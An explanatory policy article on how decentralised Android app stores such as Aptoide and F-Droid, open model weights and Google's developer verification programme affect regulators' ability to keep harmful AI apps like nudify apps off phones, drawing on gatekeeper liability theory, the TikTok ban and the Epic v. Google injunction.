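# Decentralised App Stores and the Regulation of AI Apps and Model Weights

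## How AI apps and model weights reach a device

An app store is an online service from which people download programs onto a phone or tablet. The two largest are Apple's App Store, which serves the iPhone, and Google Play, which serves most phones running Google's Android operating system. One company controls what each store offers. It checks programs and updates before listing them, a process called app review, and can withdraw a program afterwards. Because of this control, a regulator that wants AI apps to check their users' ages, or wants to get rid of nudify apps (apps that use AI to make fake nude or sexual images of real people), can order the store to act instead of tracking down every developer.

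In regulatory theory, the store is a gatekeeper, a party that can prevent another's wrongdoing by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs. Gatekeeping works best at a chokepoint, a point in a distribution chain that most traffic must pass through and where one party can block it. The regulator tries to enforce safety conditions there. A safety condition is a requirement that an AI app or model must meet to be offered, such as an age check, a ban on certain outputs, or removal on order.

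Android lets people install alternative app stores, and some of these accept any number of independent sources that users add themselves. A good deal of AI also now circulates as model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, in files that mostly travel outside app stores. How much control a regulator loses as a result depends on how apps and weights are distributed, above all on who runs the server that holds a file and who can remove it.

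### Through a central store

Suppose a small company has written a photo editor that uses a generative AI model. It first opens a developer account. Apple accepts apps only from developers who have identified themselves and agreed to its guidelines, according to Apple's *Learn about App Store security protections*. The account gives a regulator a name to go with the app, and it creates a contract through which the store can pass legal duties on to the developer without waiting for a court.

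The company then submits the app's program file, a description, screenshots, and answers to the store's questions about things like age rating. A government can make the store ask more questions, such as whether the app generates images of people.

The store then reviews the app. Amazon, which runs a store for its Fire devices, tests whether each submitted app works as described, leaves the device's functions intact, keeps customer data safe and complies with Amazon's content guidelines. Apple combines automated scans with manual checks, in which it says reviewers look for needless access to sensitive data and give apps for children extra scrutiny. A safety condition has the most force at this stage, because the store can withhold the app until the developer complies. However, a reviewer sees only what the app does during the review. Apple acknowledges that a malicious app could hide its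 behaviour completely at this stage, and relies on users to report it later.

An app that passes also needs a cryptographic signature. The signer uses a private key to compute a short code from the file, and the phone checks that code against the matching public key. If anyone has altered the file, the check fails. On an iPhone, the signature has to trace back to Apple. Android also requires a valid signature, but developers can generate their own keys, so the signature shows that two versions of an app came from the same signer, not that anyone approved them. A regulator has little to ask for at this step, but signing is useful because it ties the earlier steps to the file the user receives.

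Once it lists the app, the store can still limit it by country or by the age on the user's account, so it can apply one government's rule without applying it everywhere. Apple reviews every update as well as every new app, so it can apply a rule that came into force after the launch when it reviews the photo editor's next version. The store's last resort is to delist the app, which prevents new users from installing it and stops updates for existing users. Delisting alone does not normally erase the copies already on phones, and a determined user can keep an old copy running for years.

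Regulators rely mainly on review to prevent harm and on delisting to respond after harm has occurred. Both are much less effective if users can get the same app elsewhere.

### Aptoide and the many-store idea

Debian, a free operating system built on Linux, has long distributed software differently, through repositories. A repository is a server that holds program files and an index of them. Debian's package manager, APT, is the client, the program on the user's machine that reads the indexes and installs the files. APT keeps a list of repositories, which users can add to, and fetches each program from whichever repository has it, so the people who run one repository cannot keep a program out of another.

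Aptoide brought this arrangement to Android. Its name joins "APT" to the last syllable of "Android", and its developers, from the Portuguese Linux company Caixa Mágica, released a first version in November 2009. In *apt-get for Android*, a talk at the free software conference FOSDEM, Jacinto (2010) described the choice as "central point vs distributed repositories" and favoured distributed repositories over Google's Android Market, the forerunner of Google Play. Aptoide took from Debian the idea of a client with many sources, which is the part that matters for regulation, but it did not take APT's code. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the download tool curl, saw the talk and wrote in *My Rockbox talk at Fosdem 2010* (2010) that Aptoide had nothing in common with APT, because it did not handle dependencies (the other packages that a program needs in order to run) or use APT's file formats.

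In Aptoide's early design, a user added a store by typing its web address into the client. The client downloaded an XML index called info.xml from that address and kept a copy on the device. The index contained a format version, the number of apps in the store, the base path to the app files, and an entry for each app. Two companion files held longer descriptions and the counts of downloads and likes. The user browsed or searched the local copy, and the client then downloaded the chosen app as an APK, Android's package format, which is a compressed archive of code, resources and a manifest. Because Aptoide published the definition of info.xml and the client needed only an address, anybody could in principle host a store on their own server.

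The user-run stores seem to have relied heavily on Aptoide. A published sample of info.xml, for a store named aptoidedev, has a base path that leads to a mirror server under Aptoide's own domain. The name suggests a store run by Aptoide's developers, so the sample proves little by itself, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. At the end of 2010 the team opened a website, Bazaar Android, where anyone could create a store, and in 2012 it merged the site into the Aptoide brand. From June 2011 a companion app sent users' APK files to their stores through Aptoide's web services. A complaint on a forum for game developers, *Illegal android site Aptoide*, concerns a user's store that gave away paid apps and also had an address under Aptoide's domain. The complainant reported emailing the company about copyright and getting no reply. One forum post is weak evidence of how Aptoide generally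 treated such complaints, but it does show that the complainant thought the company could remove apps from users' stores.

Aptoide's store counts probably overstate how decentralised it was. Published figures, largely the company's own, rise from 1,600 stores in May 2011 to 350,000 in July 2013, then fall to 136,000 by April 2015 and recover to 250,000 in May 2017. The fall may reflect a change in what counted as a store. In 2013 Aptoide had only 120,000 different apps, so at least 230,000 of the stores had no exclusive app. Most presumably duplicated other stores' stock or were nearly empty.

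Aptoide let users open their own stores, but it still checked the apps in them. *App Threat Analysis* (Fernandes, 2018), a master's dissertation co-advised by Aptoide's head of research, describes these checks. Aptoide was then receiving more than 15,000 new apps or versions a day, and each had to pass two automated systems before consumers could get it. Sentinel ran the file through eight antivirus engines and periodically retested apps already in the repository, in case the engines had been updated to detect new threats. The Fake Detector used rules written by Aptoide's quality team to block apps with no genuine function, such as those containing only advertisements. After publication, users could flag an app as good, fake, a virus, in need of a licence or prone to freezing.

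Between 2016 and 2018, the flags brought in about 1,750 negative reports a day. Many were complaints about things like losing a game, and staff worked through them by date, regardless of severity. Fernandes built a tool to rank apps by threat so that reviewers could start with the worst. As she describes them, none of these systems checked for the kind of thing a safety condition on AI would cover. A nudify app that did what its listing promised, for example, would contain no virus and would not be a fake.

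It is unclear whether members of the public can still open an Aptoide store in late 2026. In a May 2024 copy of its Android app's description, Aptoide still offered "any user" the chance to create and manage a store, and said it checked all apps for viruses. In its newer, more conventional business, developers submit apps through a console called Aptoide Connect. PocketGamer.biz's *Aptoide rebrands Catappult to Aptoide Connect* reports that the console was renamed in December 2024. Developers must prove that an app is theirs. If the app is on Google Play, Aptoide confirms this through the support email address listed there. Otherwise, the developer fills in a form that Aptoide's staff review. Partner companies may then choose apps from the catalogue for their own stores and, under the May 2024 developer agreement, can drop them at any time.

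Aptoide has about 25 million monthly users and more than 400,000 apps, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Aptoide returns to Google Play after more than a decade*. Google Play began to carry Aptoide's games store in the United States in 2026. Aptoide also runs an iPhone store, which launched fully across the European Union on 18 February 2025, according to the company's announcement, which Notebookcheck (2025) reproduces. Apple still checks and signs apps that reach iPhones from outside its own store, a process it calls notarisation.

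### F-Droid and its signed repositories

F-Droid is a volunteer project that distributes free and open-source apps. Its client began as a modified copy, or fork, of Aptoide's. The fork existed by 21 October 2010, although some histories date it to 2011. In a message sent that day to the makers of a free version of Android, *'Market' app suggestion*, F-Droid's founder described his client as "based on Aptoide, with some inspiration from APKtor" (Gultnieks, 2010). He had rewritten much of its internal code so that a repository could offer several versions of one app. He also thought poorly of Aptoide's users, who as far as he could tell mostly wanted to get paid apps without paying.

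A few days earlier, F-Droid (2010) had proposed on its website that users should be able to add a repository by typing its address, clicking a link or scanning a QR code. The repository itself would be "just files" (an index, the APKs and their icons) on any standard web server. F-Droid expected that there would be one or more large repositories, that developers would host small ones for their own apps, and that some individuals would run personal ones.

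F-Droid's main repository holds more than 3,800 apps. It accepts only free software, which F-Droid compiles itself. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* explains that a description file specifies the exact state of the source code to use for each version of an app, and the server builds the app from that code in a standard, disposable environment.

According to the same 2026 paper, the server lists the results in JSON (another text format) index files that the client downloads. This process amounts to a form of app review with its own criteria, but it applies only to the one repository.

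Anyone can set up a repository of ready-made APKs in an afternoon. Following F-Droid's instructions, the operator runs a command to generate a signing key, puts the APKs in a folder, runs a second command to produce the index, and copies the folder to a web server. Users then add the repository's address to their client, and can switch off F-Droid's main repository.

F-Droid's *Signing Process* describes two sets of signatures. Each APK carries the ordinary Android signature, and the repository's operator separately signs the index. The signed index contains a cryptographic hash of each app, a short value that changes if the file does, so a client that trusts the index can detect a swapped file. The client stores the repository's key when the user first adds the repository. It then checks every new index against that key, according to Guardian Project's *Signing the Local APK Index*. An operator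 can protect the first connection by publishing the key's fingerprint beforehand. IzzyOnDroid, a well-known independent repository, includes the fingerprint in the address encoded in its QR code.

F-Droid's security model defines a repository more by its signing key than by its address. The signed index can list official mirrors, and the client uses whichever is available. According to the forum list *Known Repositories*, the Guardian Project, which makes privacy apps, offers its repository of 15 apps from its own site, Amazon's cloud and an address on the anonymity network Tor. If one host removes its copy, the others can still serve the same signed index. The operator who holds the key and the people who run the mirrors remain possible targets.

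A user can't tell from any of this whether an app is safe or lawful. The signature on the index identifies the key that signed it, and the operator decides whether to check the apps listed. Some operators may check nothing, but IzzyOnDroid's *APK Scans* describes manual checks on new apps and automatic checks on each update.

### Four designs for distribution

A federated store is a client that installs apps from many repositories, which users add themselves. The term fits F-Droid well but fits Aptoide's user-run stores less well, because the company appears to have hosted them and checked the apps added to them. This difference matters when a regulator wants a single app removed.

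| Design | Example | Who holds the files | Who can remove an app |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewed store | Apple's App Store | The store's operator | The operator, for everyone who uses the store |
| Many user-run storefronts on one company's servers | Aptoide's user stores | The company | The storefront's owner, or the company across all storefronts |
| Independent repositories read by a common client | F-Droid with IzzyOnDroid added | Each repository's operator and mirrors | Each operator, in that repository only |
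| Direct or peer-to-peer download | Obtainium, or sharing between phones | The developer's site, a code host or another user | The site or host; for a copy on a phone, its owner |

Obtainium, in the last row, is an Android client that doesn't use repositories. A user gives it the address of the page where a developer publishes an app, and it fetches new versions from there. Obtainium's *App Sources* lists the code host GitHub, direct links to APK files and, as a fallback, any web page that links to one. It also lists Aptoide and Huawei's store, so the same client can fetch apps from a reviewed store and from a stranger's website. Phones can also share apps directly. In the Guardian Project's design, a phone generates a key, signs an index of the apps it holds and acts as a small repository for nearby devices.

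A single distribution route can also combine features of more than one row. Google tells developers that since 22 July 2026, under a court order, other Android stores in the United States have been able to show Google Play's apps in their own catalogues, while Google Play completes the download. Those stores set their own content policies, but the file still comes from Google.

In all four designs, the phone's operating system installs the app. Installing an app from outside the device's default store is called sideloading, and Android users have traditionally had to allow it in the settings before adding a client such as F-Droid. Google can also enforce installation rules on certified Android devices, which are those approved to ship with its apps and services. Its developer verification programme requires developers to prove their identity and register their apps before the apps can be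 installed normally, whichever store they come from.

### Three things that travel

So far the photo editor has been a single app. For AI, the word "app" covers two quite different products, and a third product is not an app.

In the simplest case, the model runs on a remote server. The app sends the user's photo and instructions to the server and displays the result. A reviewer can test the app but cannot inspect the model, and the developer can change the model or remove a filter from it after approval without sending the store an update. However, the service works only while someone runs and pays for the server. An authority that can reach that operator can have a filter added for all users at once, including those who installed the app from an obscure repository. Shutting down the server disables the AI feature on every phone.

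A local-model app runs the weights on the user's device. Once the weights are there, the app can work offline, and no operator sees the requests or can intervene in them. The developer may include the weights in the app, so that a reviewer can at least try the combination users will get, or have the app download them after installation. The size of the weights gives developers a reason to choose the download. A model's file size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one, so 4 billion weights at 4 bits each take up about 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an app package but manageable on a modern phone. Any filter in a local-model app also runs on the device, so a user with the skill to modify the app may be able to remove it.

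The third object is the weights file by itself. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. People usually get these files from a model host, a website that stores and serves weights uploaded by others, such as Hugging Face or Civitai. The file is data and does nothing until another program loads it. It needs no Android signature, since Android never installs it as an app, and it can be copied between computers like any other file. Repositories could carry it too, since F-Droid's tools already sign and distribute files other than apps, such as media files. A safety condition on the weights has to take effect through the model's training, the host, or the program that loads the file. That program may have come from a store that reviewed it and found nothing wrong.

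## The case that decentralised stores remove the chokepoint

Governments normally enforce a rule against whoever breaks it. When offenders are hard to find or cannot pay, a government can instead put a duty on someone whose help the offenders need. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman called this gatekeeper liability in *Gatekeepers* (1986). He was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants, who can refuse to help a client commit fraud. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, explains that this approach appeals to regulators because a third party may have resources, information or authority that the state lacks.

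Kraakman set four conditions for making third parties enforce the law. There must be serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter. Private incentives to stop it must be missing or too weak. Legal rules must be able to make gatekeepers detect it at reasonable cost. The gatekeepers must also prevent it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers" (quoted in Zittrain, 2006, *A History of Online Gatekeeping*).

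A central app store seems to meet most of these conditions for a nudify app. The developer may be anonymous and abroad, so fines are a poor deterrent. The store already reviews every app, so checking for one more thing should add fairly little work. Where phones have only one store, a developer it rejects cannot take the app elsewhere.

Federated stores undermine the condition about market alternatives. If Google Play rejects an app, its developer can publish it in an F-Droid repository the same day and lose only part of the audience. Kraakman's wording does not strictly require a single supplier, though. Gatekeeping can work even when a dishonest company has thousands of accountants to choose from, as long as the law binds all of them and nearly all comply. The same could be true of many app stores. But gatekeeping fails when wrongdoers can turn to a supplier that the regulator cannot bind,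 and a federated client lets users add such suppliers at any time.

Small repositories are also a weaker type of gatekeeper. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who refuse to deal with people who fail a simple test, from chaperones, who monitor and influence a client over a long relationship. Apple and Google can do both, since they reject apps at the start and review later updates under a contract. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law paper on private firms as public enforcers, describes how regulators require firms to reserve the right, in such contracts, to inspect third parties and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. Someone who runs a repository of APKs made by strangers may have no contract with the developers, but can still choose to act as a bouncer.

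The music industry met a similar problem in the early 2000s. Napster, a file-sharing service, ran a central directory of its users' files, so it could screen file names and cut off subscribers. Grokster then distributed a program that needed no central server. The US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster in 2005 for encouraging copyright infringement, and the company closed. Zittrain points out that this achieved little, because existing copies of the program still worked and people could get near-identical software elsewhere.

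The comparison with Grokster somewhat overstates the difficulty of regulating app repositories. Grokster's users kept the files on their own computers, while an F-Droid repository normally sits on a web server whose operator can delete files. A regulator therefore has more people it can ask to remove files than the record companies did.

### The argument in four premises

The full case that decentralised stores remove the chokepoint needs four premises:

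1. Central review blocks a large share of prohibited AI apps.
2. Open repositories reach the same users as the central store.
3. The regulator cannot make anyone else in the chain act.
4. The harmful part of the product passes through the store.

If all four claims are true, then as open repositories spread, a regulator can no longer keep most prohibited AI apps off most phones by giving orders to one or two companies, though few people believe all four.

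Apple is the most prominent defender of central review. It warned in *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps* (2021) that sideloading and third-party stores would "cripple" the iPhone's privacy and security protections. According to iMore's *Apple warns of grave dangers posed by sideloading on iOS*, some bad apps get through Apple's review, but Apple believes it can deal with them quickly because it controls the store, while a third-party store might not. Apple had a commercial reason to argue this, since legislators were considering whether to make it accept other stores. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, was phoning members of Congress to warn them against it. Apple's argument was also mainly about security, and a store that is good at catching malware could still miss that a photo editor can make nude images of the people in photos.

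Apple also holds the premise about reach. In a June 2021 paper quoted by the news site iClarified, it argued that even people who prefer the App Store might have to go elsewhere for an app they need for work or school, or might be fooled by a store that imitates Apple's. Work or school requirements will hardly ever lead people to prohibited apps such as nudify apps. If open repositories do reach the same users for these apps, it will mostly be because users seek out the apps.

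Google cannot argue quite as Apple does, because Android has long allowed sideloading. Google nevertheless seems to assume that outside sources matter, because its developer verification programme makes developers identify themselves whichever store they use. That would achieve little if hardly anyone installed apps from outside Google Play. But the programme also gives Google some control over apps that it does not distribute, which counts against the premise that nobody else can act. Apple has similar control through its notarisation of apps from other stores.

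Zittrain comes closest to holding that premise. He wrote that the newest peer-to-peer networks often had no central website or service to shut down, and that the loss of these "natural points of control" would push regulators towards less palatable intermediaries, namely software developers. So even he thought that someone else could act, and he worried that governments would make them. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a law review article about corporate fraud, gives another reason for doubt. It criticises earlier work for assuming a single gatekeeper when lawyers, bankers and accountants often all act on the same transaction. An AI app also depends on several parties, so a regulator that loses the store can still try the others, including the web host, the operating system provider and, if the model runs remotely, whoever operates the server.

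Roles can also overlap. Laidlaw gives the example of a blogger, who is subject to the blog provider's terms but controls the comments on the blog. A repository operator is in much the same position, choosing which apps to list but relying on a web host that can stop serving the repository.

Any AI rule that applies only to app stores assumes that the harmful part passes through the store. This assumption gets little explicit defence. It is reasonable for an app that contains its own model, but much less so when the app downloads the weights later or relies on a remote server. The US Congress did not rely on this assumption when it acted against TikTok.

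### The TikTok ban

The *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024) prohibits anyone from providing services in the United States to distribute, maintain or update apps controlled by foreign adversaries, or their source code, through a marketplace. It also covers internet hosting services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). When the Act passed in 2024, the video app TikTok had about 170 million users in the United States and was owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The ban on TikTok was due to start on 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold the app in a way that ended Chinese control.

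The Act was an unusually pure example of gatekeeper liability. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) that it did not regulate the TikTok creators who had sued. A store or host that broke the law risked a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated TikTok as a result. For a store that served all 170 million American users, the theoretical maximum would be $850 billion. A repository that supplied 200 people would risk up to $1 million, which would ruin most volunteers if the government could find them and collect it.

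The Supreme Court upheld the Act on 17 January. TikTok cut off its American users on the evening of 18 January, and Apple and Google withdrew the app from their stores around the same time. The service returned after about 14 hours, according to TechSpot. On 20 January the new president, Donald Trump, ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the Act for 75 days, and to tell the companies in writing that they would face no liability for that period.

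Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their stores. OPB's *TikTok is back on the Apple and Google app stores* (2025) reports that they restored it on 13 February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote that the administration would not prosecute them. Even then, legal experts thought the companies might be breaking the law. The government had told the Supreme Court that it could bring a case up to five years after a violation, so a later administration could decide to prosecute. This caution makes large stores useful to a regulator. For more than three weeks, they enforced a ban that the president had said he would not enforce. An anonymous repository operator would have had much less reason to fear prosecution.

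Copies already on people's phones stayed there, as they usually do after a delisting. In a notice reproduced by iClarified, Apple told American users that they could not reinstall the apps after deleting them, restore them to a new device, make in-app purchases or start new subscriptions. iDrop News' *TikTok Returns to the App Store (For Now)* describes the removal as fairly low-stakes at first, because most active users already had the app. It mainly affected new users and people changing phones. The lack of updates would have mattered more over time, as the app stopped working properly with new versions of iOS and Android. The removal also kept TikTok from sending security fixes until the stores restored the app (Michigan Public, 2025).

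The interruption on 18 January affected far more people because TikTok itself blocked the service, even for people who already had the app. A local-model app has no such service to cut off, so a store ban would barely affect its existing users until something broke.

In February, while both stores still excluded TikTok, the company began offering its Android app on its own website, according to *TikTok to let US Android users download app via kits* (Singh and Ward, 2025). Android users could then install and update the app without Google Play. iPhone users had no such option, according to Profit's *TikTok sidesteps U.S. app store barriers with Android package downloads*. The ban therefore stopped new installs on the iPhone but not on Android, as one would expect if decentralised stores remove the chokepoint.

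However, TikTok offered these downloads after the president had suspended enforcement, so its example is weak evidence of what would happen if the government tried to stop them. TikTok was also famous enough that people would look for it on its own website. The maker of an obscure AI app would find it harder to get its users to do the same.

The ban also covered AI apps, because it applied to everything ByteDance made. Apple's list of 11 affected apps included Gauth, an AI study assistant. ByteDance later handed TikTok's American business to a joint venture, but by late January 2026 iPhone users in the United States could no longer download several of ByteDance's Chinese apps, including the AI chatbot Doubao, according to iThinkDifferent's *Apple blocks ByteDance Chinese apps for US iPhone users*. People had previously got round the regional limits by using a Chinese App Store account. 9to5Mac's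 *Apple reportedly geoblocking downloads and updates of ByteDance-owned apps in the US* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired, reports that a valid Chinese account no longer helped. A company that controls the only practical way to install apps on a device can close such a workaround for every user at once.

The TikTok ban was easy for app stores to apply in one respect, because it depended on who owned the app, which Apple and Google could establish from the developer's account. Most safety conditions on AI depend on what the app does, which a store has to find out by reviewing it.

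### How much blocking is lost

The premises can be put into a simple formula. Suppose people try to install harmful AI apps from several sources. Each source *i* receives a share *s* of all the attempts and refuses a fraction *r* of those it receives. The share of attempts blocked, *B*, is then the sum over all the sources:

*B* = *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + *s*₃*r*₃ + …

The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any measurement.

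| Illustrative case | Calculation | Attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One store refuses 80% | 1.00 × 0.80 | 80% |
| 5% of attempts move to repositories that refuse nothing | 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0 | 76% |
| 60% of attempts move to those repositories | 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0 | 32% |
| 60% move, and the operating system stops half of them | 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.50 | 62% |

The store's 80% refusal rate reflects the premise that central review works, and the 5% and 60% figures reflect the premise that open repositories reach the same users. The zero in the second and third rows assumes that nobody else can act. The last row drops that assumption and has the operating system stop half of the attempts that moved.

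If a share *m* of attempts leaves a store that refuses a fraction *r*, and someone else stops a fraction *q* of the attempts that left, the regulator loses *m*(*r* − *q*). If 60% of attempts leave a store that refuses 80%, the loss is 48 percentage points when nobody else acts and 18 when the operating system stops half of those that left. If the operating system were as effective as the store, the loss would be zero however many people moved. The loss is also small when the store's review is poor to begin with. If a store refuses only 20% of harmful apps, the regulator can lose at most 20 points, even if every user leaves.

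Much depends on *m*, the share of attempts to install *harmful* apps that move. This could be far higher than the share of all Android installs that come from outside Google Play, because developers rejected by a store have the strongest reason to publish elsewhere, and people who badly want a prohibited app have the strongest reason to follow them. But someone who only tries a nudify app because it appeared in a search or an advert may not bother to add a repository.

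People may also try the central store first and go elsewhere only if they can't find what they want. Suppose 100 people look for an app in the central store, which blocks 80 of them, and 60% of those 80 then get it from a repository that has no restrictions. Those 48 people get the app, as do the 20 the store didn't block, which leaves 32 without it. The same number would be blocked if 60% of the original 100 had gone straight to the repository. A regulator would therefore need to know how many people keep looking after the store blocks them, as well as how many already use another store.

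The table has no number for the premise that the harm passes through the store, because the formula includes only installs of harmful apps. A formula that included every attempt to obtain a harmful capability would need one. Suppose half of the people who want to make fake nude images download weights from a model host that refuses nothing, and load them into a general image program that any store would approve. The store that refuses 80% of harmful apps would then block only 40% of the attempts, even if it were the only app store.

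## The case that control moves to the operating system

The company that controls a phone's operating system can set conditions on apps it does not distribute, because the operating system installs every app. On this view, courts and legislators have opened up the stores but left Apple and Google with a stronger form of control. A rule about installation can cover apps from any source, including a brand-new repository, while a store can refuse only the apps that developers submit to it. The claim is that *q* in the formula above, the share of departing attempts that somebody else stops, can be high.

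Some of the fiercest critics of Google's developer verification agree that it gives Google this kind of control. According to TechRepublic's *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree*, Marc Prud'hommeaux, a member of F-Droid's board, called it a "choke point" and warned that it could end F-Droid in its present form. Google denies that it is closing Android. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, users can still choose among many sources, and those who accept the risk can still install apps from developers who have not identified themselves.

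### How developer verification works

Google announced the programme in August 2025 as a measure against malware and financial scams. It wants to make it harder for scammers to quickly publish another app anonymously after Google takes one down. The programme covers certified Android devices, which also carry Google's malware scanner, Play Protect, as 9to5Google's *Google will require developer verification to install Android apps, including sideloading* explains.

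Suppose the company with the photo editor decides to publish it only through its own F-Droid repository. Under the full programme, it first opens an account in the Android Developer Console, a website for developers who distribute apps only outside Google Play. An individual would have to show government identification. A company needs a D-U-N-S number, a nine-digit business identifier that is free but can take up to 28 days to obtain. The account costs $25.

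The company then registers the app's package name, a unique identifier such as com.example.photoeditor, along with the key it uses to sign the app. A developer who has lost the key cannot register the app. If another developer already uses the name, Google may reject the key or require an additional review. Google allows several keys for one package name. This is useful for apps in F-Droid's main repository, because the copy F-Droid compiles may carry a different signature from the developer's own.

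Google says registering an app takes less than ten minutes (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Android app stores will also be able to register apps for developers who authorise them to, using tools Google (2026) announced in June.

In June 2026 Google began adding a system service to most Android devices that checks, when somebody installs an app, whether a verified developer has registered it. Winaero's *Google Introduces Limited, Unverified Developer Registration for Android Apps* describes a plan in which the phone queries Google's servers but stores the answers for common apps. The user doesn't notice the check unless the app is unregistered, in which case the normal installation fails, as do updates to a copy already on the phone.

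Because a registration includes the signing key, the check should also stop altered copies. Someone who removes the nudity filter from a local-model app has to sign the altered file with a different key, which won't match the original developer's registration. They could publish the file under a new package name, but would have to identify themselves to Google for it to install normally. This helps a regulator a little with local-model apps, since removing the filter from one copy does much less harm than distributing the altered app to thousands of people.

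Google exempts apps that an organisation installs on devices it manages, on the grounds that the organisation's own IT staff have vetted them. It also leaves out devices in countries under sanctions.

### Small accounts and the slower route

Students and hobbyists can open a free account without showing identification. The account lets them share apps with up to 50 devices, according to Google's *Register for limited distribution on Android devices*. Google first planned a limit of 20. The owner of each device has to authorise it through a QR code or a link.

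To reach 10,000 phones this way, a developer would need 200 accounts and 10,000 separate authorisations, which rules out mass distribution through limited accounts. A developer with a single account could still supply a nudify app to every pupil in a school class.

Google has built a slower route, called the advanced flow, for installing unregistered apps. The user turns on developer mode in the phone's settings, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone and authenticates again. They must then wait 24 hours before confirming the change with a fingerprint, a face scan or the device's PIN. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. The phone still shows a warning for each app, which they can dismiss with a tap.

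Google designed these steps to protect people from scammers. The restart cuts off a phone call or remote connection that a scammer may be using to direct the victim, and the waiting period gives the victim time to think. But someone who wants a nudify app is not being tricked and only has to wait a day. They only have to do this once, since the setting carries over to their next device. The delay may put off people who act on impulse, such as a teenager who has just seen an advert, but it is unclear how many.

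Users can avoid the wait with the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool that developers use to install apps on a phone by typing commands on a computer. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) confirms that Google has kept ADB exempt. Anyone who can follow a short set of instructions could use it to install an unregistered app in a few minutes.

### How far the check reaches so far

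As of early December 2026, developer verification does not yet apply to independent repositories. Google began enforcing it on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but in this first phase only for apps from seven stores: Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and the stores of Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Vivo and Transsion. Each store belongs to a single company that a regulator could already approach directly.

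The worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 with the same seven distributors. Over several months, Google will extend it to every source of apps, including websites and open-source repositories. Google says registered apps already make up over 99% of Android installs, although the apps that most worry regulators may well be in the remainder.

On Android, the argument that control has moved to the operating system therefore depends on a change Google plans to make in 2027. Google has already revised the plan, adding the limited accounts after developers objected to its original proposal and later raising their cap. It could loosen the rules again before they reach F-Droid's users, or tighten them afterwards.

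### Google's terms for rival stores in the United States

Google also sets conditions for whole stores, though in the United States a court has restricted how it does so. Under Google's *Policy Coverage*, Google Play does not normally accept apps that let users install other apps, which rules out rival stores. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over its control of Android apps, and in December 2023 a jury unanimously found that Google held an illegal monopoly. In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival stores in Google Play for several years and to give them access to its catalogue of apps.

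Google appealed and lost, then agreed a settlement with Epic that would have spared it from carrying other stores. *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an analysis by Nancy Rose, an economics professor at MIT, who advised the court that the settlement was unlikely to help Google's competitors catch up in time. The companies withdrew the proposal in July 2026, which left the original injunction in place, according to *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (Siddiqui, 2026). Google began to comply on 22 July. The injunction applies only in the United States.

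Aptoide's games store, Aptoide Games, became the first rival store in Google Play that August. American users can now find it by searching Google Play and install it without downloading an APK separately. Popa (2026), in *Google had to open the Play Store. Lisbon got there first*, notes that Aptoide had distributed its store through Google Play in Android's early years, until Google's rules on competing stores forced it out.

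Aptoide returned through the Play Catalog Access Program, which sets conditions for entry. A store pays $5,000 a year for security and policy reviews. It must belong to an organisation, serve users in the United States, and keep malware below 1% over a rolling 30 days. It may not use Google's catalogue to distribute apps abroad, or charge users extra for apps it has only through the catalogue. According to a news report that Tsai quotes, Google also requires stores to respect intellectual property and to let users update and uninstall their apps.

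A percentage cap makes sense for malware, which even a careful store will sometimes miss, but it allows many failures. If Google counts installs, a store with a million installs a month could deliver almost 10,000 malicious ones and stay in the programme. A regulator that wanted to ban nudify apps would presumably not accept a similar allowance.

The programme also has no rule about what AI apps may do, and rival stores set their own content policies, as Google's *Play developers' app and game listings in the US* confirms. Apps that a rival store takes from Google's catalogue have already been through Google's review, but those the store adds itself have to meet only the store's own standards and Google's safety requirements. Google may therefore carry stores that offer apps it would reject from Google Play.

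On 13 August, Donato held a hearing to check how well Google was complying. Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps" and found only physical shops, including Walmart. Donato told Google to fix this, and wanted the search to work for every variation that was "even only 70 percent properly phrased" (Stanciuc 2026, *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*). He also objected to a banner asking users if they were looking for something else, and to making them press a View button before they could see the Install button, a step not required for ordinary apps. He gave Google a week to make the changes.

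### Registered stores elsewhere

Outside the United States, Google has created its own programme, Registered App Stores. McNeal (2026) reports in *Android opens enrollment for program that brings one-tap sideloading for app stores* that stores could apply from 27 October 2026 and that Google set the launch for 1 December. Joining is optional, and stores that don't join keep their current installation process.

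The main attraction of a registered store is convenience. Users of an unregistered store must confirm each installation and update by hand, while a registered store can install an app with one tap and update it in the background, according to Europa Press' *Las nuevas tiendas registradas para Android ofrecerán una experiencia de instalación similar* (2026). In an early design published by Android Authority, a registered store also automatically receives permission to install other apps, so the user doesn't have to grant it in the settings.

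In return, the store operator must verify its organisation, show that it has permission to offer the apps in its catalogue, publish its terms and privacy rules, and provide customer support. It must also submit apps and updates for security checks. Rietkerk (2026), in *Google maakt installatie alternatieve appwinkels op Android makkelijker*, puts the fee at $10,000 a year.

| | Play Catalog Access | Registered App Stores |
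|---|---|---|
| Where | United States | Other countries |
| Start date | 22 July 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Why Google offers it | A court injunction | Google's own decision, first proposed in its settlement with Epic |
| Annual fee | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Malware | Below 1% over a rolling 30 days | Apps and updates submitted for checks, with extra fees above a threshold |
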